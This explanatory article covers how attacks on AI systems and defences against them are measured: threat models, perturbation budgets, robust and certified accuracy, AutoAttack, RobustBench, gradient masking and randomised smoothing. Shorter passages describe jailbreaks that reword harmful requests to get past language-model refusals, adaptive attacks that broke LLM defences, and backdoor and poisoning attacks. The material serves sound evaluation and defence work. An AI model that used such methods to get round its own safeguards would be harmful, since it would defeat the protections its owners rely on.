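# How defenders and attackers of AI systems measure success

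## The owner, the attacker and what each one measures

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on AI systems and of protections against them. These attacks exploit the way the systems learn from data, unlike attacks that use a stolen password or an unpatched server. Nearly all work in the field involves an owner and an attacker. The owner, whom many papers call the "defender", is the person or organisation that runs an AI system and protects it. The attacker wants the system to do something the owner does not want. The owner needs numbers to decide whether a protection is worth having, and the attacker needs them to decide whether an attack works. Researchers take both roles, often in the same paper.

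The field developed around image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return a label. In a typical case from *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), the classifier VGG-19 correctly labels a photograph of a robin with 98.23% confidence. The attacker then shifts the brightness of every pixel by at most 4 parts in 255. People still see the same robin, but the classifier returns a wrong label. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example and the change a perturbation.

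The attacker can calculate such a change. Training a classifier means reducing its loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets further from the correct one. The attacker uses calculus to find whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), then changes every pixel by the same amount in the direction that increases the loss, in a single step.

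The owner of a language model usually has a different worry, that the model will answer requests it should refuse, such as one for instructions to make a chemical weapon. In a jailbreak, the attacker rewords or disguises such a request until the model answers. A person, a fixed rule or another model then determines whether the answer was harmful enough to count as a success.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic guards its models against jailbreaks with classifiers that screen each exchange. The results cover the three things an owner wants to know. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the system, and none found a method that drew answers to all eight test questions in the detail an unprotected model would give. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, or about one exchange in 2,000. It needed a fortieth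 of the computation of an earlier design by the same team. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and added 23.7% to the computation of running the model.

### The threat model

These results mean little unless we know which attacker the owner had in mind. A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and may change, and what resources they may use. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because an attacker without limits always wins. They could flip bits in the classifier's stored weights, or replace the robin with a photograph of a cat, which the classifier would be right to label "cat". A claim to withstand attacks in general is therefore either trivially false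 or impossible to test.

The threat model applies to the attacker too. If an owner claims protection only against changes up to a certain size, a successful attack that uses a larger change may be worth publishing, but it does not refute the claim.

The two main kinds of attack are untargeted, where any wrong label counts as success, and targeted, where the classifier must return a particular wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. With ten labels, nine count as success for an untargeted attack and only one for a targeted attack, so the best possible untargeted attack succeeds at least as often as the best targeted one. Some goals concern only one type of error. For example, the owner of a malware detector worries about malicious files that pass as harmless, but may not care about harmless files flagged as malicious. A jailbreak is closer to a targeted attack, because a garbled reply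 is a kind of error but doesn't help the attacker.

An attacker's knowledge of the system matters as much as their goals. An attacker with white-box access knows the system's design and weights and can compute gradients directly. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs, which may be a full set of confidence scores or just the final label. Grey-box access covers everything in between, such as knowing the design but not the weights.

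An owner who keeps a model's weights secret is still vulnerable to attack, at least if the model is an image classifier. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it with full access, and use the result against the real target.

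For this reason, Carlini and colleagues ask owners to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. They allow the owner a small secret, as cryptographers keep a key secret while publishing the algorithm. The owner must be able to replace the secret easily, and an attacker must not be able to work it out by querying the system. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack.

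The difference can be very large. Defensive distillation, which trains one network on the outputs of another, cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced three new attacks that succeeded against defensive distillation on every image tested. The 0.5% figure had measured the defence only against the older attacks.

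Comparing results across attacks can reveal this sort of mistake. More knowledge or an easier goal cannot hurt an attacker, so if a system holds up better in the owner's tests against white-box attacks than black-box ones, or against untargeted attacks than targeted ones, somebody has run the supposedly stronger attack badly. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) calls this symptom "hardness inversion".

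Everything so far concerns attacks on a finished system through its inputs, which the NIST taxonomy calls evasion when the system is a classifier. The taxonomy covers several other kinds:

- In poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters training data so that the finished system goes wrong.
- In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains the system to respond to a hidden trigger, such as a small pattern in a picture, and shows it the trigger later.
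- In model theft, or model extraction, the attacker uses queries to recover information about the model's design or weights.
- In the extraction of private data, the attacker gets the model to reveal material from its training set, which may include medical records.

Attacks with different goals have their own success rates, and there is little point in ranking those rates against one another. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers attacks on AI systems acting in the physical world, contrasts a backdoor that produces the exact action an attacker wanted with a printed patch that only makes a system worse at its task. If both had a success rate of 80%, they would still pose different dangers.

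### How large is a change?

For pictures, the threat model usually limits the attacker with a single number ε, called the perturbation budget. The attacker may use any altered picture x′ for which D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the original picture and D is some measure of the distance between the two.

Three distances dominate the literature. Take a grey picture of just four pixels, with brightness running from 0 for black to 255 for white, and suppose the attacker makes this change:

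| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 120 | 180 | 230 |
| Altered | 56 | 120 | 172 | 230 |
| Change | +6 | 0 | −8 | 0 |

The ℓ0 distance counts the pixels that differ, so here it is 2. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, here √(36 + 0 + 64 + 0) = 10 levels of brightness. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel, here 8 levels. Researchers usually rescale brightness to run from 0 to 1, which makes the ℓ2 distance 10/255, or about 0.039, and the ℓ∞ distance 8/255, or about 0.031. The ℓ0 distance stays at 2.

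The ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances can rank the same two changes differently. Suppose the attacker changes all four pixels of an image by 8 levels. The ℓ0 distance is 4, the ℓ2 distance is 16/255 and the ℓ∞ distance is 8/255. If the attacker instead changes only the first pixel, from 50 to 250, the ℓ0 distance falls to 1, the smallest possible for any change, but the ℓ∞ distance rises to 200/255.

The most common budget is ε = 8/255 under ℓ∞. RobustBench, a public ranking of protected image classifiers, usually uses it for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attacker may change every red, green and blue value in the picture at once, each by at most 8 of its 255 steps, or about 3% of the range. A value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

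That is 17 possibilities for one value. The four-pixel picture has 17⁴ = 83,521 versions within the budget, and a computer could test them all in moments. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. The number of permitted versions can have 3,780 digits, which is too many to test one by one. Testers instead run attacks that search for a harmful version, but a failed search does not prove that none exists.

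Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small steps matter using a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who moves every value by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the total by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. With ε = 8/255 and m = 0.01, the total rises by about 0.001 for four values and about 0.96 for 3,072. The largest change to any one value is the same in both cases, but the effect on the total is 768 times as great.

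A budget must also be stated with the scale it is measured on. In the best-known example from the same paper, ε is 0.007, which corresponds to a single step of brightness in the network's own units. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same step is about 0.004. Results at a few chosen budgets can also give an incomplete picture, so *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which compares 15 attacks and 16 defended models, plots accuracy and attack success against the whole range of ε.

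Carlini and colleagues concede that limits of this kind are a poor match for real threats, and a small distance is only a stand-in for a change that people will not notice. They defend the practice on the grounds that the limits are exact, and that a system which fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against a freer attacker as well. That seems right, but a system that passes the test may still fail against an attacker who is not bound by its limits.

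Changes to an image can be measured in pixel steps of 1/255, but words have no such scale, and an attacker can make a jailbreak as long and strange as they like. The threat model therefore has to set other limits. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreaks, assumes an attacker who may write any prompt but may not retrain the model, see its training data or write the opening words of its reply. Those assumptions suit a model behind a company's interface, but not one whose weights anybody can download and retrain. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds computing effort to what a threat model should state, alongside the attacker's knowledge and the limits on changes to the input.

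### Two sets of numbers

The owner has three measures. The first is robust accuracy, the share of all test inputs that a system gets right both unchanged and under every perturbation within the budget, or in practice under every perturbation that testers tried. The second is clean accuracy, the share of unattacked inputs that the system gets right, which is called final accuracy when measured with the protection in place. The third is what the defence costs. Each measure seems to have a counterpart on the attacker's side, and the attacker seems to have some additional measures.

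| What the owner measures | What the attacker measures |
|---|---|
| Robustness: robust accuracy | Attack success rate: the share of targets on which the attack succeeds, within a stated number of attempts |
| Final accuracy | Errors inflicted on honest users, for an attacker who wants to disrupt the service |
| Cost of the defence: computing, delay, labour | Work factor: the effort needed to break the system |
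| No obvious counterpart | Imperceptibility: how far people fail to notice that an input has changed |
| No obvious counterpart | Transferability: how well an attack built on one system works on another |

The first row has given rise to the claim that the attacker's measures are simply the owner's reversed. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, write that attack success rate provides "the same information" as robust accuracy, seen from the attacker's side. In other papers the claim is true by definition. *CARE* (2024), a framework for testing security software such as malware detectors, defines the attack success rate as the share of attacks that get past the detector and the defence success rate as the share that do not, so the two add up to 100%. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language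 Models* (2026) defines a model's robustness as one minus the expected damage from the worst permitted attack. If the three permitted attacks have expected damage of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.40, the model's robustness is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60.

But we can't tell from a definition whether the numbers that owners and attackers report are related in this way. *RobustBlack* (2024) states the relation between success rate and robust accuracy only for a model that makes no mistakes before the attack, and few models are that accurate.

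The cost row is less reliable. A dollar the owner spends on protection doesn't save the attacker a dollar, so *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021), which treats the contest as a game, gives each side its own costs and rewards. The success rate doesn't measure the attacker's effort either. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) describes two language models for which the attack success rate is 100% within the allowed number of queries, although one takes ten times as much effort to break.

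Imperceptibility is one of the measures that only the attacker seems to have. Guo and colleagues point out that it conflicts with success, since stronger perturbations usually work more often and are easier to see. An owner might also be interested in this tradeoff. Lorenz and colleagues put a simple automatic detector in front of an unprotected CIFAR-10 classifier and multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of altered pictures that the detector missed. AutoAttack and DeepFool had each succeeded on 100% of the pictures without the detector. With one version of it in place, AutoAttack's rate fell to 7% and DeepFool's to about 55%.

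## Adversarial robustness: how often a system stays right under attack

A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if the classifier labels it correctly in every version that the budget permits. Take n test pictures x₁ to xₙ with correct labels y₁ to yₙ, a classifier f and a budget ε. Then:

robust accuracy = (number of pictures xᵢ for which f(x′) = yᵢ for every x′ with D(xᵢ, x′) ≤ ε) ÷ n

The permitted versions of a picture include the unchanged original, which is at distance 0. A picture the classifier already gets wrong therefore counts as a failure, so robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy.

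The measure takes the worst case for each picture and averages over pictures. A classifier that gets 99.99% of a picture's permitted versions right still fails on that picture, because the attacker will pick one of the others. In tests with fog, blur and other natural damage, the tester instead applies the damage without trying to cause an error, and averages the results.

The definition assumes that no change within the budget alters the correct label. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the public ranking of protected classifiers, uses established budgets small enough for this to hold. A budget of 128/255 would let the attacker turn every picture into the same flat grey. A classifier must give that grey a single label, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy could not exceed 10%.

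### Why attacks overestimate and proofs underestimate

Nobody knows how to compute robust accuracy exactly for a large network. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so every known exact method can become impractically slow as the problem grows.

Testers therefore bound the true figure from above and below. An attack that changes the label proves that a picture is unsafe, but a failed attack does not prove it safe, so accuracy measured under real attacks is either correct or too high.

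A certificate is a mathematical proof that no permitted change to a picture will make the system label it wrongly, and certified accuracy is the share of pictures that have one. A picture without a certificate may still be safe, so certified accuracy is either equal to the true share of safe pictures or below it. Suppose that five pictures out of ten are safe. If an attack breaks only four of the other five, the measured accuracy under attack is 60%. If a proof method succeeds on only four of the safe pictures, certified accuracy is 40%. The tester then knows that the true share is between 40% and 60%.

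Interval bound propagation, a common proof method, can miss safe pictures because the ranges it calculates are too wide. It replaces each pixel value with the range of values the pixel could take, such as 112 to 128, and works out the range of every later value in the network, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, the picture is safe. The ranges come out too wide because the method ignores how values depend on one another. Suppose two units both copy a value between 0 and 1, and the next unit subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always 0, but subtracting the ranges gives anything from −1 to 1.

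Some researchers have measured the same network both by attacking it and by certifying its robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and ran it on a network for reading handwritten digits that came with a certified figure. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained easy-to-verify "student" networks to imitate "teacher" networks. The teachers had undergone adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples generated during training.

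| Network | Budget (ℓ∞) | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit reader tested by Croce and Hein | 0.3 | 93.32% | 93.96% |
| CIFAR-10 student of Melis and colleagues | 2/255 | 65.08% | 68.39% |
| CIFAR-10 student of Melis and colleagues | 8/255 | 35.84% | 36.69% |
| CIFAR-10 teacher of Melis and colleagues | 2/255 | about 0% | 72.41% |

We know the true figure to within a few points for the digit reader and the students, but we know very little about the teacher's. The verifier could not settle any of the first ten pictures it tried within 1,000 seconds each, so Melis and colleagues put the teacher's certified accuracy at about zero. That result reflects the difficulty of the proof and is not evidence that the teacher is weak. The teacher withstood AutoAttack better than its student did.

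An owner choosing between the two has to decide how much a guarantee is worth. The student's robustness is proven for 65% of pictures, while the teacher has a higher score that a future attack could lower. Past experience somewhat favors the teacher. When Croce and Hein retested adversarially trained networks, many scored only three to five points below the figures their makers had reported.

### AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard

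The basic tool of most tests is projected gradient descent. It repeats the step of the fast gradient sign method many times, and after each step it moves any value that has left the budget back to the edge. The tester has to choose a step size, and a bad choice can make a weak defence look strong. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that the tester has nothing to tune. It has four parts:

- **APGD-CE** takes 100 gradient steps to raise the usual training loss, called cross-entropy. It starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.
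- **Targeted APGD-DLR** runs the same search with a different loss, and aims in turn at each of the nine wrong labels that the classifier scores highest.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label.
- **Square Attack** makes random changes and keeps those that help. It sees only the classifier's scores, and may send 5,000 queries per picture.

The attacks run in sequence, each on the pictures the network still classifies correctly, and a picture counts as safe only if all four attacks fail on it. One CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 69.62% under APGD-CE alone, 29.73% under targeted APGD-DLR, 29.10% under FAB and 66.77% under Square Attack. Its accuracy under all four was 26.93%, lower than under any single attack, because another attack succeeded on some pictures where FAB had failed. The network's makers had reported 66.9%.

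Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components, mostly from papers at leading conferences. For all but one, it found lower accuracy under attack than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. AutoAttack used the same four attacks with the same settings on every network, yet it reduced accuracy more than most of the tests that defenders had designed for their own systems.

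RobustBench turned this procedure into a leaderboard. Its maintainers run AutoAttack themselves on each submitted network, with ε = 8/255 under ℓ∞ or 0.5 under ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 under ℓ∞ for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They accept only networks that have usable gradients, always give the same answer for the same picture, and don't solve an optimisation problem to produce that answer. Croce and colleagues argue that defences which break these rules often make standard attacks fail without making the network much safer.

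Small departures from the procedure matter when the top entries are close. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes a test that left out FAB and used a fixed quarter of the test images, which gave accuracies about 0.5 points higher than the leaderboard's. Such figures are good enough for comparing networks within one paper but not for comparing them with entries in the official ranking.

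### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

A common reason for an inflated robustness score is gradient masking, where a defence makes the gradient useless to the attacker but doesn't remove the adversarial examples. This can happen unintentionally. Cross-entropy loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Suppose a network gives the correct label a score of 2 and another label a score of 1, which the standard formula turns into probabilities of 73% and 27%. Multiplying all the network's scores by 100 changes none of its answers, but p is now so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1. The loss is then 0 and stays there under small changes to the pixels, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow.

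Croce and Hein took a network whose large scores weakened an attack and divided those scores by a constant. The network's answers did not change, but the same attack became much more effective. Their DLR loss avoids this problem by dividing the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring other label by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct label scores 5 and the others score 3 and 1, the ratio is 2/4. Multiplying every score by 100 gives 200/400, which is the same ratio.

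The loss an attack uses can decide the whole result. One CIFAR-10 network in the study had a clean accuracy of 93.52%, which fell to 89.48% under APGD-CE and to 0.00% under targeted APGD-DLR. A tester who ran only APGD-CE would have ranked it far above every other CIFAR-10 network in the study.

AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. Croce and colleagues describe a network whose makers reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack lowered that to 18.50%, but much of the drop came from Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. This was the hardness inversion described earlier, a sign of masking. When the testers ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient attacks achieved.

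A fixed set of attacks can't replace adaptive ones. Once designers know that a defence will face the four attacks in AutoAttack, they can end up, even unintentionally, with a defence that stops those four and little else. RobustBench acknowledges this, treats AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary, and invites outsiders to submit better attacks. Its stated focus is the best known robust accuracy, meaning the lowest figure that any test has produced. However, adaptive attacks take a lot of time and can't be standardised, because each is specific to one defence.

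Later work has continued to lower earlier robustness figures. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews several examples. An attack called Margin Decomposition did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 protected networks. TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, turned out to mask gradients under certain training settings. Diffusion purification, which uses an image generator to clean each picture before the classifier sees it, lost its apparent robustness once testers computed the gradients correctly and sampled enough of the generator's randomness. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to defeat most of twelve language-model defences that had looked nearly unbreakable in earlier tests.

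### The current records

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the top CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard classifies 93.6% of the 10,000 test pictures correctly without an attack (its clean accuracy) and 75.28% under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 (its robust accuracy). The network uses a method from *MeanSparse* (2024), which takes an adversarially trained network and adds a step that replaces values close to their average with the average itself. This removes small variations that an attacker could exploit.

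The leaderboard's best ImageNet network classifies 78.80% of images correctly without an attack and 62.12% under attack. The ImageNet attack budget is 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 budget, so comparing robust accuracy on the two datasets doesn't show how much harder ImageNet is.

Progress was steady but slow. The best CIFAR-10 entry in 2021 had a robust accuracy of 66.56%, and the record rose by less than nine points over about three years. It has not changed since. All 98 CIFAR-10 networks that Bunzel counted at this budget date from 2024 or earlier, and their average robust accuracy is 53.44%. Even the record holder is less accurate on ordinary pictures than the best unprotected networks.

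In September 2026, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues reported a higher number in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, 76.63% on CIFAR-10 at the same budget, without any adversarial training. Their network passes the picture through simulated oscillators that influence one another and start in random states, so the same picture can get different labels on different runs. The leaderboard's rules exclude this.

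The paper used a version of AutoAttack for randomised classifiers, which averages the gradient over 20 runs before each step. It says that its figure is not directly comparable with the leaderboard. One reason is that randomness changes what a score means. Suppose a classifier labels an altered picture correctly on 90% of runs. A test that runs it once will usually record a correct answer. But an attacker who can submit the picture ten times will get at least one wrong answer with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

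There is also good evidence that 76.63% is too high. When Habibi and colleagues tested their network on adversarial examples built on a separate network, a ResNet-50, accuracy fell to 70.59%. That attack used no knowledge of the target, so this is another hardness inversion. Square Attack had left accuracy at 81.81% and so gave no sign of masking. A network can therefore pass one check for masking and fail another. This evidence puts the network's robust accuracy at about 71% at most, which is not a record but is impressive for a network that never trained on adversarial examples.

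### How close is the nearest failure?

Robust accuracy at a single budget treats a picture that fails after a change of 1/255 in the same way as one that fails at 8/255. The owner can get more detail by asking how small a change is enough. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) writes this smallest distance, in the ℓ2 case, as

R(x) = the minimum of ‖x′ − x‖₂ over all x′ that the classifier gets wrong

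The same definition works for any other distance. If the classifier is wrong before any change, R(x) is 0. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of pictures with R(x) greater than ε. Plotting it for every ε gives a curve that starts at clean accuracy and never rises.

Here are two imaginary classifiers, tested on the same five pictures. The numbers are smallest distances in steps of 1/255:

| | Smallest distances | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
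|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0, 3, 9, 10, 12 | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Classifier B | 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Classifier B is perfect at 4/255, where A is mediocre, but useless at 8/255. An owner who ranked them at a single budget would see only one of these results, and which one would depend on a budget chosen by convention. The curve also helps check the attack. The attack is broken if accuracy stays well above 10%, the rate expected from random guessing, at a budget large enough to turn all CIFAR-10 pictures grey.

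If a linear classifier chooses between two labels by the sign of w·x + b, the smallest ℓ2 distance from x to the decision boundary is exactly |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂. With w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), that is 20/5 = 4. Deep networks have no such formula, so the distance again has to be bounded from both sides. An attack like FAB gives an upper bound and a certificate gives a lower bound, and either can be exact.

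An average distance can still hide the weakest inputs. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, planted such inputs in the training set. They took training pictures close to a boundary between labels (1% of the set in the main tests) and gave each one the wrong label that a reference network ranked most likely. After training, they kept the pictures for which the network had learned the wrong label and looked for the smallest change that would make it output the original label.

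With ordinary adversarial training, 91.10% of these pictures flipped back within 8/255, and 61.13% did so within 4/255. A conventional attack at 8/255 succeeded on 36.82% of the ordinary pictures that the network had labelled correctly. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Jung and Szyller chose pictures near a boundary and then trained the network to mislabel them, which made them likely to be fragile.

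Three kinds of adversarial training gave similar robust accuracies, between 49.79% and 52.72%, but the share of planted pictures that flipped back was 91.10% for one, 88.59% for another and 64.29% for TRADES. So networks with nearly the same robust accuracy can differ a lot in how they handle their most fragile inputs.

### Randomised smoothing

Exact proof methods become too slow for very large networks. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) avoid this problem by proving robustness for a modified classifier. Given any classifier f, the smoothed classifier g makes many copies of a picture x, adds random noise to every value in each copy, and returns the label that f gives most often. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

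A small deliberate change should have little effect among much larger random ones. To turn this into a proof, suppose that there are only two labels and that f gives the correct one to a share p of noisy copies, where p is more than half. If an attacker moves the picture by an ℓ2 distance d, the proof must find how large d can get before g changes its answer.

We know p but nothing else about f, so we must assume the f for which the attacker's move does the most harm. Cohen and colleagues show that this worst f divides the space of pictures with a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Only the noise along the direction of the move then matters, and the noise in any single direction follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

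Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse of this function. Since a share p of the noisy copies falls on the correct side, the boundary must be at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the attacker moves the picture d closer to it, the share on the correct side is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

The smoothed classifier keeps its answer while this share is above one half. Φ(z) is above one half exactly when z is positive, so the condition is Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ > 0, or d < σΦ⁻¹(p). The certified radius is therefore

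R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. In the worst case, a move of 0.3 lowers the correct label's share from 90% to about 75%, and a move of 0.6 lowers it to about 53%. A move of 0.7 changes the answer because the share falls to about 45%.

With more than two labels, the radius also depends on the share p₂ of the runner-up, and the formula becomes R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)). If the runner-up has only 5% in the example above, because other labels share the rest, the radius grows to about 0.73. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from this information alone, because for any longer move there is some f with the same shares whose smoothed answer changes. The actual f may well be more robust, so the certificate can underestimate how far the input can move before the smoothed answer changes.

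The owner can't know p exactly and has to estimate it by sampling. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the correct label, the owner can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least about 0.87, and the radius shrinks to about 0.56. The guarantee therefore has a small chance of being wrong, which the owner can reduce by taking more samples, though that requires more computing. The guarantee also covers only g, so an owner who deploys f gets no protection from it.

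A radius of 0.64 can't be compared directly with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, because they use different distances. Changing each of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, which is far outside the radius. If every value changes at once, a certificate of 0.64 guarantees safety only up to a change of about 3/255 in each.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0, choosing the best noise level for each radius. An attacker with a radius of 1.0 could change one color value in a picture from 0 to 255, or about 1,000 values by 8 levels each. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 24.8% at 2.0, a gain of about six points in seven years. On CIFAR-10, the same method certifies 44.3%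 at a radius of 0.75.

At the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 under ℓ∞, the highest certified accuracy in the comparison by Melis and colleagues is 40.39%, for a network with a specialised design. The best attack-tested network has 75.28%. Because these are different networks, the difference does not measure the error of either test. An owner can currently choose a network with guaranteed results on about four pictures in ten, or one that has so far withstood attack on about three in four but without a guarantee.

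Even a proof depends on the software that produces it. Talluri mentions SoundnessBench, a set of test cases that its makers used to find bugs in three established verifiers. A buggy verifier can certify an unsafe picture, and then certified accuracy is no longer a reliable lower limit.

### Attacks outside the budget

Both kinds of test cover only the changes that the budget permits. People will see no difference if a photograph is shifted sideways by one pixel, but some pixel values may change by 100 levels or more wherever a dark area meets a light one. The shifted picture is then far outside a budget of 8/255, so the owner can't use a robust accuracy of 75% or a certificate to predict how the classifier will label it.

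Robustness to attack may carry over to other conditions. Croce and colleagues found that, among the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy also tended to do better on pictures with noise, blur and similar damage, and on pictures from other sources. But nobody chose that damage to cause errors, so these results give little evidence of how the networks would perform against an attacker who switches to a new method.

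MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark that Talluri reviews, comes closer to that situation. It tested 16 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Average results had been improving, but the networks did worse than random guessing when the attacker could choose the most damaging option. Talluri's own tests, which combine several distances with other kinds of change, found a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness in leading networks.

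Averages can mislead here. Suppose each of three attacks breaks three pictures out of ten, and no two attacks break the same picture. Accuracy is 70% under each attack, so the average is also 70%, but an attacker who can use all three breaks nine pictures, which leaves accuracy at 10%. Adding attacks can lower worst-case accuracy but never raise it, so the result from MultiRobustBench depends heavily on how strong its strongest settings were. That result is not a forecast for any particular system, but an owner whose attackers can choose their method should expect something closer to the worst case than to the average.

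One response is to keep training a network on new types of attack as they appear, while preserving its resistance to the old ones. Talluri describes such work, covering more than 100 combinations of attacks. This training helps networks keep what they have learned, but it doesn't guarantee resistance to types of attack they weren't trained on.

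## Final accuracy: what protection costs honest users

Protecting a classifier usually changes its answers on ordinary pictures as well as on attacked ones. The owner gives up the difference between final accuracy, which is measured with the protection in place, and what an unprotected system would have achieved:

accuracy cost = clean accuracy of the unprotected system − final accuracy

Final accuracy is easy to measure, but the accuracy lost to protection depends on which unprotected system the owner would have used instead. The top CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard for ℓ2 attacks gets 95.51% of ordinary pictures right. That is about 4 points below the best unprotected network, which gets 99.50%, but slightly above an unprotected network of a similar design, which gets 95.34%.

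### One leaderboard, several references

Papers on protected networks rarely report what an unprotected network would have scored. In July 2026, Bunzel supplied these figures for all 186 adversarially trained networks on the leaderboard, in four test settings. Most of the reference accuracies come from Papers with Code, a website that collects published results. They include the best unprotected network, the median one and the median of the top ten, each calculated with and without networks that used extra training data. Bunzel also compared each protected network with the best result available by the year it appeared, and with an unprotected network of the same or a similar architecture (the arrangement and size of its layers).

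These are the average accuracy costs in percentage points. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Test setting | Protected networks | Against the best network | Against the median network | Against a matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
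| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The first comparison suits an owner who can deploy any network. The matched comparison comes closer to measuring how much adversarial training itself lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, matching architectures removes more than a third of the 12-point gap, because many protected networks use designs that were never the most accurate. Matching by year makes almost no difference, since the best unprotected CIFAR results date from 2019 and 2020.

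The averages also include some very poor networks, one of which is 54.77 points less accurate than the best unprotected network. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ∞ are only 5.9 points below that network on average. The ten most robust networks still lose 21.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 13.1 on ImageNet.

The matched figures are weakened by inexact matches. Bunzel found a partner for 184 of the 186 networks, but 94 of the partners are related architectures, used because nobody had published an accuracy for an unprotected version of the same architecture. On CIFAR-100, only ten matches are exact.

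The CIFAR-100 figure of 17.5 points is probably too high. The top network there has a final accuracy of 75.13%, and Bunzel places it 20.21 points below its proxy. The proxy would therefore score 95.34%, which is the accuracy listed for the same kind of proxy on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. A related unprotected network gets only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, and measured against that, the accuracy loss would be 5.6 points. The average over the ten exact matches, 14.0 points, is a safer estimate, although ten networks is a small sample.

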